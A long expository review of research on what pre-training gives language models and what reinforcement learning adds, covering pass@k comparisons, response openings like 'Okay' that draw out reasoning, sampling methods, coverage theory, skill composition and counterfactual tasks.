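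For Olmo 3 7B, the best program found raised the pre-trained model's IFEval score to 68.5%. The same methods reached only 26.6% with an untrained network, presumably because even nonsense text can satisfy some instructions, such as a word limit. The program that reached 68.5% was about 3 megabytes, compared with roughly 24 terabytes of text in Olmo 3's pre-training. Programs longer than about a kilobyte barely improved the post-trained model's score, because it was already close to its best.

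On this account, pre-training puts good instruction following within reach, and post-training makes it available almost immediately. This claim is more careful than Zhou and colleagues' original one and has better evidence. However, post-training for both model families in this comparison included training data for IFEval, which may explain part of the effect. Also, for the other family, SmolLM3, the pre-trained model's best score was 49.6%, against 70.5% after post-training. The 21-point gap may only mean that the researchers didn't find the right program, or it may mean that the pre-trained model lacked something.

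Yang (2026) argues in *Continually Self-Improving AI* that a thousand examples can also draw out reasoning, citing LIMA as a parallel, though the model in the reasoning experiment had already been instruction-tuned.

A short program can also be hard to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the length of the finished program but not the work of producing it. Someone has to know what the model should do and write the examples, or let the model make many attempts and check the results.

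## Is the ability to reason already present after pre-training?

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write long solutions in which they check their steps and change course. They learned this largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and their scores in maths and programming rose sharply. If the pre-trained model can solve the same problems, only less often, reinforcement learning has made an existing ability reliable. If it fails no matter how many attempts it gets, the ability is probably new.

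*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions whose only post-training was reinforcement learning on maths problems. The trained versions solved more problems on every maths test when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose to tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

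Training can raise a model's success rate per attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves over many attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each on 5% of attempts. Training raises the success rate to 90% on one problem but lowers it to 0.1% on the other, so the average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve both, but the trained model has only a 23% chance of solving the problem it got worse at, so its average pass@256 is about 61%.

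A model given many attempts can also get the right answer by luck. In the AIME, an American maths contest for school students, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would hit the right answer within 256 attempts 23% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions behind the rarest successes. In GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, the base model got 25 problems right on fewer than 5% of attempts, and it had written at least one sound solution for 24 of them. It had done so for 5 out of 6 AIME problems. So luck doesn't explain most of the successes, though six problems is a very small sample, and hard problems like these determine which model scores higher when many attempts are allowed. Luck matters much less in programming, where code has to pass every test, but the programming comparison started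 from models that already had post-training.

A bigger limitation is that someone has to recognise the correct attempt. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning and tested it on 120 AIME problems. Training nearly doubled its pass@1, from 10% to 19%, but both versions solved about 61% of the problems within 256 attempts. Without an answer key, the obvious way to choose among attempts is to take the most common answer. On the 30 problems from 2024, the base model found the right answer to 11 within 16 attempts, but the right answer was the most common one for only 5. For the other six, someone who already knew the answer would have to pick it out of the attempts. The trained model found the right answer to 12 problems, and it was the most common answer for 8.

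### Better answers without training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get better single answers from a base model without any training or checker. They bet that the solutions a model considers most probable are better than its typical ones. Their method samples from what they call the power distribution:

p_α(x) ∝ p(x)^α

Here x is a complete solution and p(x) is the probability the base model gives it. With α = 4, a solution that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

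Most language models have a setting, called temperature, that sharpens probabilities one token at a time. This can favour different solutions from sharpening the probabilities of whole solutions, because a token that leads to many mediocre solutions can be more probable than one that leads to a single good one. Suppose a model can write only three solutions. One has a probability of 0.4. The other two have 0.3 each and begin with the same token, which therefore has a probability of 0.6. Raising the probabilities of whole solutions to the fourth power gives the most probable one a 61% chance. Raising each token's probability to the fourth power instead favours the shared first token, so the most probable solution comes up only 16% of the time.

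Karan and Du approximate the power distribution by repeated rewriting, because there are too many possible solutions to list. The model writes a stretch of text, the program picks a random point in it, and the model rewrites everything after that point. In the simplest version, the program always keeps the rewrite if the model assigns it a higher probability than the old text, and sometimes keeps it if the probability is lower. With α = 4, the program keeps a rewrite half as probable as the old text one time in eight.

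Karan and Du report that single answers produced this way nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and beat it on some tasks outside maths. Zhang and colleagues got weaker results with newer models. On MATH-500, the method raised the scores of two Qwen3 base models by two to three points, less than a fifth of the gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME problems, it produced no consistent gain, and the share of responses that never reached a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. The method can help only when correct solutions are also probable, which is presumably less common on hard problems.

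### Two tokens that bring out reasoning

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found a much simpler method. They supplied the first two tokens of the response and let the base model write the rest. In one example, the problem is to find how many students attend a school if 834 of them, two-thirds of the total, take music. Olmo 3 7B immediately gave the wrong answer, 1002, when its response began with a new line and "Answer". When the response began with a blank line and "Okay", the model worked through the problem and got the correct answer, 1251.

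Wang and colleagues found this opening without using any correct answers. They took the 20 openings that the model itself was most likely to write, and had it complete 16 responses with each opening on each of 30 practice problems. They then measured how much the final answers disagreed:

entropy = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

In this formula, p(a) is the share of the 16 responses that gave answer a. The entropy is 0 bits if all the responses agree and 2 bits if they split evenly among four answers. Wang and colleagues chose the opening with the lowest average entropy, which was 0.44 bits, compared with 1.46 when the model chose its own opening. Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, since a model can make the same mistake every time, but it was a good guide here. When they later scored 500 openings against the true answers, the chosen one ranked eighth, about one point behind the best.

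The table shows Olmo 3 7B's accuracy on a single attempt. The last column shows a version that the Allen Institute trained from the same base model using only reinforcement learning.

| Test | Base model | Base model with fixed opening | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 42% | 78% | 75% |
| GSM8K | 45% | 86% | 61% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 50% | 70% | 69% |
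| AMC 2023 (contest maths) | 31% | 60% | 66% |
| AIME 2024 | 12% | 23% | 35% |

The same opening worked for every problem and test. For Qwen3-14B, a different opening ("Alright,") raised the MATH-500 score from 72% to 87%, as much as reinforcement learning did.

Longer responses alone don't explain why the opening helps. Some other openings led to responses twice as long but lowered accuracy, and accuracy on MATH-500 with ten random openings ranged from 27% to 47%. Without a supplied opening, Olmo began most of its responses with a single line break, and only a quarter of those were correct, compared with 72% of the responses that began with a blank line.

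The base model clearly already had the ability to solve most MATH-500 problems, since it solved 94% of them at least once in 16 attempts, even without the fixed opening. The AIME results are less clear. The opening recovered only about half of the gain from reinforcement learning, and the trained model solved 69% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 57% for the base model. Reinforcement learning seems to have helped with the hardest problems in a way that a good opening doesn't.

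### Where the trained model differs

Reinforcement learning makes the same openings more common. In Wang and colleagues' own training runs, the probability that Olmo began with a blank line and "Okay" rose from 14% to 65%. When the base and trained models were given identical text, their next-token predictions differed most for the first two tokens of the response and were similar after that.

To find out how much the start matters, they had one model write the opening and the other continue it. These are the results on MATH-500:

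| Opening written by | Rest written by | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1% |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7% |

For problems of this difficulty, reinforcement learning mostly taught Olmo how to begin. The base model did as well as the trained model after a good opening and almost as well after a poor one.

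Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect on the harder AIME problems. Making Qwen3-4B-Base start with "Alright" raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the way to the trained model's 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, 90% of the full gain.

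These responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model still made roughly 250 choices in each. Matching 96% of the tokens therefore doesn't show that the base model can already do 96% of the reasoning. Simple rules couldn't replace the trained model's choices. A rule that inserted "Wait" at points where the trained model tended to pause cut accuracy to 4.5%, less than half the base model's score. Using the base model's most likely token at each point of disagreement gave an accuracy of 14.7%. In the successful responses that Zhang and colleagues examined, three-quarters of the trained model's changes were to ordinary wording, not to words like "Wait". As with Hewitt and colleagues' chess programs, much of the skill may depend on the few choices where the two models differ.

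Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined how a model's activations change during training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations as a combination of a few features, many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as a line break. They used the same set of features throughout training to see which ones grew stronger. In a small Qwen2.5 model, these were mainly features for arithmetic symbols, breaks between steps and the formatting around answers.

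Much of the measured improvement was also in formatting. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the share correct in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. In one example, the model had the right answer before reinforcement learning but got no credit because it left out the required tags. When Du and colleagues artificially strengthened the formatting features without reinforcement learning, the stricter score rose to 19.2%. This model already had post-training, so the result shows how a short run of reinforcement learning can raise a score, but not what a base model can do.

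Du and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model with extra pre-training on mathematical text. They chose 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong when it always picked its most probable next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled 64 attempts at each problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once. But these problems weren't very hard for it. It was right on 24% of single attempts and solved 91% of the problems within 16 attempts, so the result is weak evidence about problems that a base model almost never solves. The model may also have seen some of the 29 problems before, since the pre-training data of earlier Qwen models apparently included test questions.

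Other experiments by Du and colleagues suggest that some reasoning ability is harder to draw out. Worked examples in the prompt raised a model's GSM8K score from 40% to 75%, almost matching the 76% it reached after reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it only from 36% to 45%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61%. Du and colleagues also identified a group of features that the model needs for arithmetic after reinforcement learning. Artificially activating these features in the pre-trained model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 points that reinforcement learning had added. The features stayed active throughout a solution after reinforcement learning, but faded as the pre-trained model wrote.

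Another 2,000 training steps also raised the small Qwen2.5 model's accuracy in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%. The 29 problems came from a different model, so they can't show whether these extra successes were latent too.

The models in these studies are all small, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and many of the reinforcement learning runs were short. Wang and colleagues' own runs lasted 300 steps, and Zhang and colleagues used a version of their model from step 460. Leading developers train far larger models for much longer. A short run has little time to do more than make existing behaviour more common. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which trained models found solutions that their base models had not.

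### Reasoning borrowed from other models

Wang and colleagues suspected that "Okay" works because the model had learned to associate the word with careful reasoning, since it opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training data. To test this, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of that data and repeated part of the mid-training. They then started the model's responses to MATH-500 problems with a blank line and "Chicken". A model trained on the original text scored 2.4% with this opening, and in one case made up a problem about chicken nuggets instead of solving the one it was given. The model trained on the edited text scored 37.2%, about the same as with "Okay". After the full 100 billion tokens of edited mid-training, the model scored 77% with "Chicken".

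The researchers also broke the link by putting "Okay" in front of questions in the training text as well. The model then responded to "Okay" by writing another question, and its score with that opening fell to 0.2%. Instructions worked similarly. After they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text, telling the model to "think duck duck goose" worked about as well as telling it to think step by step.

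The word is therefore arbitrary, but Olmo may have learned some of the reasoning it triggers from the traces, which were written by other models, including Alibaba's QwQ and versions of Google's Gemini and Nvidia's Nemotron. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's solutions, unlike reinforcement learning, can extend the range of problems a model solves. If so, part of Olmo's apparently latent ability may come from those models' reinforcement learning.

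The same may be true of Qwen, which most of the studies above used, but its training data isn't public. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a recent base model, tests with many attempts are "especially informative after the reasoning stage". That suggests some base models now receive dedicated training in reasoning before post-training. A good result from such a model is weak evidence about what pre-training on human text can do.

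There is less evidence from models without these traces, and it is mixed. The "Okay" opening already improved Olmo's accuracy at the end of pre-training, before the model had seen the mid-training data. A typical continuation at that stage was "Okay, so I'm not sure", while after mid-training it was "Okay, let's see." "Hmm" worked almost as well as "Okay", even though it opens only 13 of nearly 150,000 traces. This may be because people also write "Hmm" when they are thinking aloud. So the model seems to have learned something about reasoning from ordinary text.

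But the opening became much more effective during mid-training. With "Okay", Olmo scored 32% on MATH-500 after 10 billion tokens of mid-training and 75% after 100 billion. The traces can't explain all of this improvement, because the mix also contains a lot of other maths. The shorter run also stopped before the training algorithm had reduced the size of its adjustments to the weights, which usually improves a model. In a more direct comparison, Wang and colleagues raised the share of traces in the late training data of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, from 0.55% to 10% while keeping the total amount of data the same. The model's score rose from 19% to 25% with the "Okay" opening, and from 5% to 10% without any opening. The effect was real but limited, much like the drop in Olmo's maths score when its developers left out the traces and instruction data.

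Llama 3.1 8B is the least favourable case for latent reasoning. Meta released it in July 2024, before the first reasoning models that wrote such traces. Wang and colleagues found no opening that helped it much. It scored 0.5% on MATH-500 with the prompt used for Olmo, and 2% with "Okay" added. Nearly all its responses lacked a recognisable answer, so these scores partly reflect a failure to understand the task. With four worked examples in the prompt, it scored 19%, and adding "Okay" reduced that to 15%. Yet Yue and colleagues found that, over many attempts, Llama 3.1 8B caught up with the version trained by reinforcement learning, as the Qwen models did. That may be partly because the training improved Llama less, since Wang and colleagues cite earlier reports that Llama models gain little from reinforcement learning until they have had more training on maths.

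Hu and colleagues describe research that may explain the difference. Some base models already check their work, set smaller goals and backtrack after a mistake. These models improved a lot with reinforcement learning, while models without these habits gained little from the same training. Human text contains examples of all these habits, but most published solutions leave out the false starts that fill reasoning traces.

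Wang and colleagues changed the words in the traces but left the reasoning in place. The decisive experiment would be to repeat Olmo's mid-training without the traces, and then search again for an opening that brings out reasoning. Until someone does this, the evidence supports only the claim that pre-training on human text gives a model some ability to reason through problems, which it may show only rarely. Much of the reliable reasoning in recent base models may come from traces that other models wrote.

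## What can reinforcement learning add that pre-training did not supply?

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from solutions it writes itself, so the result depends heavily on which solutions the base model can already write. A short calculation shows how much this training could improve the model if it worked perfectly.

Developers usually reward correct solutions and add a penalty for moving away from the base model. Let π₀ be the base model, π the model in training, and r the reward for giving solution y to problem x. The aim is to maximise

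expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence here measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rewriting the objective in terms of π* gives β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so no policy does better than π*.

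Suppose a correct solution gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies the probability of each correct solution by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, before rescaling. A base model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has odds of 1:99. The formula raises these to about 22,000:99, or a success rate of 99.6%. Because every correct solution is multiplied by the same factor, their relative probabilities stay as they were after pre-training, and a solution with a probability of zero stays at zero.

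### Some attempts have to succeed

Networks give every token at least a tiny probability, so exact zeros hardly matter. The practical limit is sampling, because training can reinforce a solution only after the model has written it. If a solution occurs once in 100,000 attempts, the formula would raise its probability to 18%, but the model has only about a 1% chance of writing it in 1,000 attempts.

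Training compares attempts in groups, often of 4 to 32 per problem, using this score:

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

When all attempts in a group fail, each scores zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a reward for the final answer arrives only at the last token. A solution that is right until its last line therefore gets no more reward than a nonsensical one.

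Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use "coverage" for the probability that a pre-trained model gives to good responses. They measure gaps in it:

Cov_N = share of responses in the data for which p_data(y | x) / p_model(y | x) ≥ N

Chen and colleagues measure coverage by the share of responses that are at least N times rarer under the model than in the data, so a lower share means better coverage. They prove that this share determines, up to a constant factor, how much a user loses by taking the best of about N attempts.

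Loss is an unreliable guide to coverage because it averages over all responses. Suppose one response in a thousand is of a rare kind, and a training set of 500 responses contains none of that kind. A model that fits this set perfectly gives the rare kind a probability of zero, so its expected loss on new data is infinite even though it covers 99.9% of responses. Loss can also fall while coverage gets worse, as happened during training in one experiment with graph puzzles.

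Next-token training nevertheless tends to produce good coverage, according to the same paper, although the proof assumes the model can represent the data exactly. Good coverage of the data helps with a task only if the data contains correct solutions reasonably often. Web text does for school algebra, but it is much less clear that it does for problems nobody has written about.

### How training reaches rarer solutions

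The sampling calculation assumes that the model stays the same, but training changes the weights after every batch, and what the model learns on one problem affects how it does on others. Suppose the solution that occurs once in 100,000 attempts (0.1⁵) has five steps, and the model gets each right 10% of the time. If practice on easier problems raises that rate to 50%, the full solution turns up about once in 32 attempts. At 90%, it turns up in 59% of them. Developers can also replace π₀ with the partly trained model, so that the penalty is for moving away from that model instead of the original.

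Long training runs should therefore achieve more than short ones. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reported that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) cites this result as a sign that new reasoning abilities emerge from continued training on difficult problems, though its own shorter runs showed none.

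Four of ProRL's researchers also worked on *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which found contrary evidence. It checked which questions models could solve within a fixed number of attempts before and after reinforcement learning. Overall, the models lost more questions than they gained. The formula for π* can't account for these losses, because it never lowers the success rate on any question. In real training, however, a model uses the same weights for every question, so improving its answers to one can worsen its answers to another.

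Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how little pre-training is enough for reinforcement learning to work. They pre-trained a model with a billion weights on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning without worked solutions raised the share of GSM8K school mathematics problems solved on one attempt from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as fine-tuning on one worked solution per problem followed by the same reinforcement learning. Some runs on copies saved before 10 billion tokens failed to improve, however, and the 18% comes from a run that worked.

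Reinforcement learning straight after pre-training raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but after supervised fine-tuning it raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning largely caused the narrowing reported in earlier work. That doesn't fit Yue and colleagues' maths results very well, because their models had no supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, though worked solutions in the Qwen models' pre-training data might have had the same effect. Bansal and colleagues also measured only up to 32 attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues' base models sometimes needed hundreds to catch up.

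On the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset, reinforcement learning alone scored lower than fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. A model four times larger started from a higher score but gained no more from reinforcement learning than the small model, whereas adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the small model's pre-training substantially increased its gain. Extra attempts per problem helped much less than this text. In a separate experiment, training with 64 attempts per problem reached about the same accuracy as training with 5.

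### Combining skills the model already has

A model may be able to do every step of a solution but never combine the steps. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine them. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names. One function, func_16, removes adjacent repeated letters, so "tiheass" becomes "tiheas". They first trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on what each function does, then hid the definitions. A Level 1 problem applies one function, a Level 2 problem applies one function to the output of another, and so on.

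Reinforcement learning on Level 2 problems raised accuracy from 5% to around 30% at Level 3 and from 1% to 15% at Level 4, although the model had never trained on problems that deep. The test problems also used functions that hadn't appeared in the reinforcement learning. Training on Level 1 alone brought Level 1 accuracy to about 90%, but left accuracy near zero from Level 3 upwards.

At deeper levels, the trained model also solved problems that its starting point could not. At Level 5, its lead over the starting point grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. At Levels 1 and 2, the lead shrank with more attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' comparisons. Yuan and colleagues argue that ordinary test sets hide new skills because they mix easy problems with hard ones.

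The model's mistakes changed as well. Before this training, more than half of its failures at Level 3 came from overlooking that there was more than one function. Afterwards, it no longer made that mistake, and most of its errors came from carrying out single functions incorrectly.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of puzzles with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on combined string functions, but not on Countdown, they solved 35%. A model that had learned to combine string functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

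Other studies agree that the training problems must require combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained separately on pairs of maths skills often scored above 69% on each skill, but failed in almost all cases when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough to teach a model to combine them.

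But Llama already solved some Level 2 problems before training on them, so reinforcement learning had successes to reward. Llama had also been through post-training, and its pre-training text presumably contained a lot of code with one function inside another. The experiment doesn't show what happens to a model that never combines the skills.

### Three starting points

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that what reinforcement learning can do depends on whether the base model produces complete solutions in a feasible number of attempts and whether it can carry out each component skill when told to. If both hold, reinforcement learning amplifies solutions the base model can already produce. Yue and colleagues' results fit this case, as do the 29 problems that Du and colleagues' base model solved within 64 attempts.

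A model is "composition-limited" if it has the skills a task requires but rarely combines them into a complete solution. Reinforcement learning can help if the model occasionally succeeds. Otherwise, it needs examples of how to combine the skills, easier problems first, or rewards for intermediate steps. A model that lacks some of the skills is "acquisition-limited" and usually needs training on more text or fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can help.

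Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each problem requires two to four operations, including both F and G, and an attempt succeeds only if every intermediate string is right. Three small models first had supervised training on F alone or on both operations separately. Some then saw 100 or 300 examples of the two combined. All of them then had the same reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded on new problems before and after reinforcement learning.

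| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 100 combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17 | 0.1 → 23 | 0.5 → 40 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6 → 45 | 55 → 98 | 5 → 31 |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75 → 99 | 96 → 99 | 19 → 87 |

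After learning F and G separately, all three models performed each operation perfectly on its own. None of them solved any new problem combining the two in 64 attempts, and reinforcement learning did not improve the two Qwen models. Without a complete solution to reward, it could not teach them to combine the operations they had already learned.

Gemma seems to contradict this, since it also started at zero and reached 48%. But according to its training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each before reinforcement learning. If it solved each of the six only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts, which was apparently enough for training to build on. However, this explanation came only after the result. From the test on new problems, it had wrongly appeared that Gemma produced no correct answers to reward.

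The evidence for the measure of component skills is weaker. Models that learned G only from 300 combined examples used it correctly in some complete solutions, but almost never when asked to perform G alone. Qu concedes that the measure has not yet been shown to predict more than sampling complete solutions does. The table does suggest that separate knowledge of G matters. After the same 300 combined examples, Qwen3 solved 75% of problems if it had already learned G, and 0.3% if it hadn't.

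### Does reinforcement learning invent new strategies?

Two controlled studies from the summer of 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new strategies. In June, Krishnamurthy and colleagues reported that it selects among the strategies a model already has and improves them, and they saw no new ones. In July, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe reported in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) that it builds new ones.

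The June study used arithmetic modulo 11 with the numbers replaced by arbitrary symbols. In evaluation problems, the model gets a starting number and a list of steps and must find the result. In inversion problems, it gets the result instead and must find the starting number. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 worked solutions to problems of two to five steps. They trained some versions only on forward solutions, which apply the steps in order and solve an equation if the start is unknown. They trained others only on backward solutions, which undo the steps from the end, or on a mixture of the two. They then applied reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps. The table gives accuracy on these longer problems before and after reinforcement learning.

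| Strategies shown | Evaluation problems | Inversion problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward only | 97% → 99% | 11% → 11% |
| Backward only | 12% → 12% | 39% → 96% |
| Both | 64% → 97% | 27% → 94% |

Models already trained on both forward and backward reasoning learned within about 40 training steps to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. Models trained on only one strategy improved only on problems suited to it, if at all. They never learned the other strategy, even though it would have earned far more reward.

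The June study also tested chains of three to five linked problems, and reinforcement learning improved performance on them only if the fine-tuning data had included chains of two. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note the tension between this finding and Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues' reinforcement learning began with pairs of functions, which their model sometimes got right, while the June study's began with chains of at least three. Without practice on pairs, the June study's model may never have completed a chain.

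Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small network from scratch, so they knew everything it had seen. They pre-trained it on random chains of single rewrites in an artificial alphabet. For example, one rule turns "a" into "qs", another turns "q" into "nd", and each also works in reverse. In reinforcement learning, the network had to reduce a long string to a given letter within 256 tokens. Solving the harder problems one rewrite at a time would have taken more tokens than that.

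During reinforcement learning, the network learned to take shortcuts. It might go directly from "nds" to "a", skipping "qs", or make two unrelated rewrites in a single line. On the two hardest groups of problems, the pre-trained network solved nothing in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it solved some within 16. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so invalid shortcuts could have earned it too, but the network learned mostly valid ones.

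Fine-tuning on the network's own correct solutions helped at first and then stalled, partly because the network also learned mistakes that happened to appear in them. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and a faulty shortcut appears in one success and four of the six failures. Fine-tuning uses only the successes, so it teaches the network to use the shortcut about half the time. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, and it makes the shortcut less likely because the shortcut is more common among them. Yuan and colleagues found a similar gap. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same Level 2 problems never got their model above 2.6% at Level 3.

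Differences in design help explain why only the July study found new strategies. Its token limit made the taught method useless on hard problems, whereas in the June study a model that had learned both strategies could get nearly perfect scores with them. Training also lasted much longer in the July study, where the shortcuts took over only after about 12,500 iterations. The June runs lasted 500 to 1,000 steps and adjusted only a small set of added weights.

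Incentive can't be the whole explanation, since the forward-only models had a strong incentive to change strategy. After twenty training passes over examples of a single method, they probably almost never tried another. The penalty for diverging from the starting model was stronger in the June study, with β at 0.05 instead of 0.001, but that probably mattered less. Even at 0.05, the ideal factor for a correct solution is e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the penalty would hardly rule out any solution common enough to appear in training.

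The studies also differ in what they count as new. A shortcut in the July study compresses steps that the network already knew, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues might call improving an old strategy. Both studies found that earlier training has to supply the material that reinforcement learning builds on. The July network developed shortcuts reliably only if its pre-training text often contained several reductions in a row. When the researchers kept the number of reductions about the same but scattered them, the shortcuts mostly failed to appear. Still, going from no successes in 1,024 attempts to some in 16 is a real gain in ability, even if the strategy doesn't count as new.

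Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits within 128 tokens. They first taught it to remove one gate at a time, using invented names for the gates. On circuits too long for that method, it rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, with up to 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27 of 40 at the easiest of these difficulty levels and 4 of 40 at the hardest. Every solution used at least one valid shortcut.

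Some of the model's shortcuts went beyond what training had required. In one kind of expression, the model had learned to drop a part of a circuit that is always false, and it correctly did the same in another kind on 7 of 9 circuits. But it never simplified "(X and Y) or X" to X, a different type of simplification that would have applied in 11 circuits.

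## How do models fare on tasks unlike their training text?

A task can differ from the training text in several ways. It may combine familiar parts in a new way, like the nested string functions in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. It may change a rule, for example by asking for sums in base 9. Or it may depend on a concept the text never mentions, as writing Python would for someone who had read nothing written after 1930.

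Nobody can know exactly what is new to a model trained on trillions of tokens from the web, whereas an experimenter who trains a small network on an invented alphabet can. Researchers therefore use tasks that are rare on the web, or train models on text that can't contain the concept they want to test.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce one by adding enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, relative to its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

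He measures the difficulty of generalising with Kolmogorov complexity, written H:

generalisation difficulty = H(test solution | practice solution) / H(test solution)

The practice solution is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice examples, and the test solution is the shortest program that does well enough on the test. The difficulty is the length of the shortest program that turns the practice solution into the test solution, divided by the length of the test solution. If the test solution is 1,000 bits long and a 200-bit program can produce it from the practice solution, the difficulty is 0.2. Even a task that looks impressive has zero difficulty if the practice solution already passes the test.

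Chollet therefore objects to compression because the shortest program for past examples leaves out everything they didn't require, including things that a changed situation might require. Preparing for an uncertain future, he writes, is "antagonistic to policy compression".

The objection is weaker against pre-training than against a program tuned to one game. Web text comes from so many situations that a model has to retain a great deal to predict it. Solomonoff's ideal predictor also keeps longer programs that fit the data, not just the shortest. But a trained network is not Solomonoff's predictor, so how well it adapts has to be tested by experiment.

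Chollet's definition also makes pre-trained models hard to score. A model that seems to learn a task from three examples in its prompt has already been trained on trillions of tokens of text. Whether that text counts as prior knowledge or experience, it makes the same test score less impressive.

### Familiar tasks with changed rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed an assumption in each of 11 kinds of task. One task was addition in base 9, where 25 + 36 is 62, not 61, because each column carries at nine. Another used "ThonPy", an invented language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. Models also had to give chords for a retuned guitar and judge whether a chess opening was legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places.

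GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 mostly did better than chance under the changed rules, but much worse than under the usual ones. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. To check whether the models understood the changed rules, Wu and colleagues also asked simpler questions, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20). GPT-4 usually answered these correctly but still did worse on the main task than under the usual rules.

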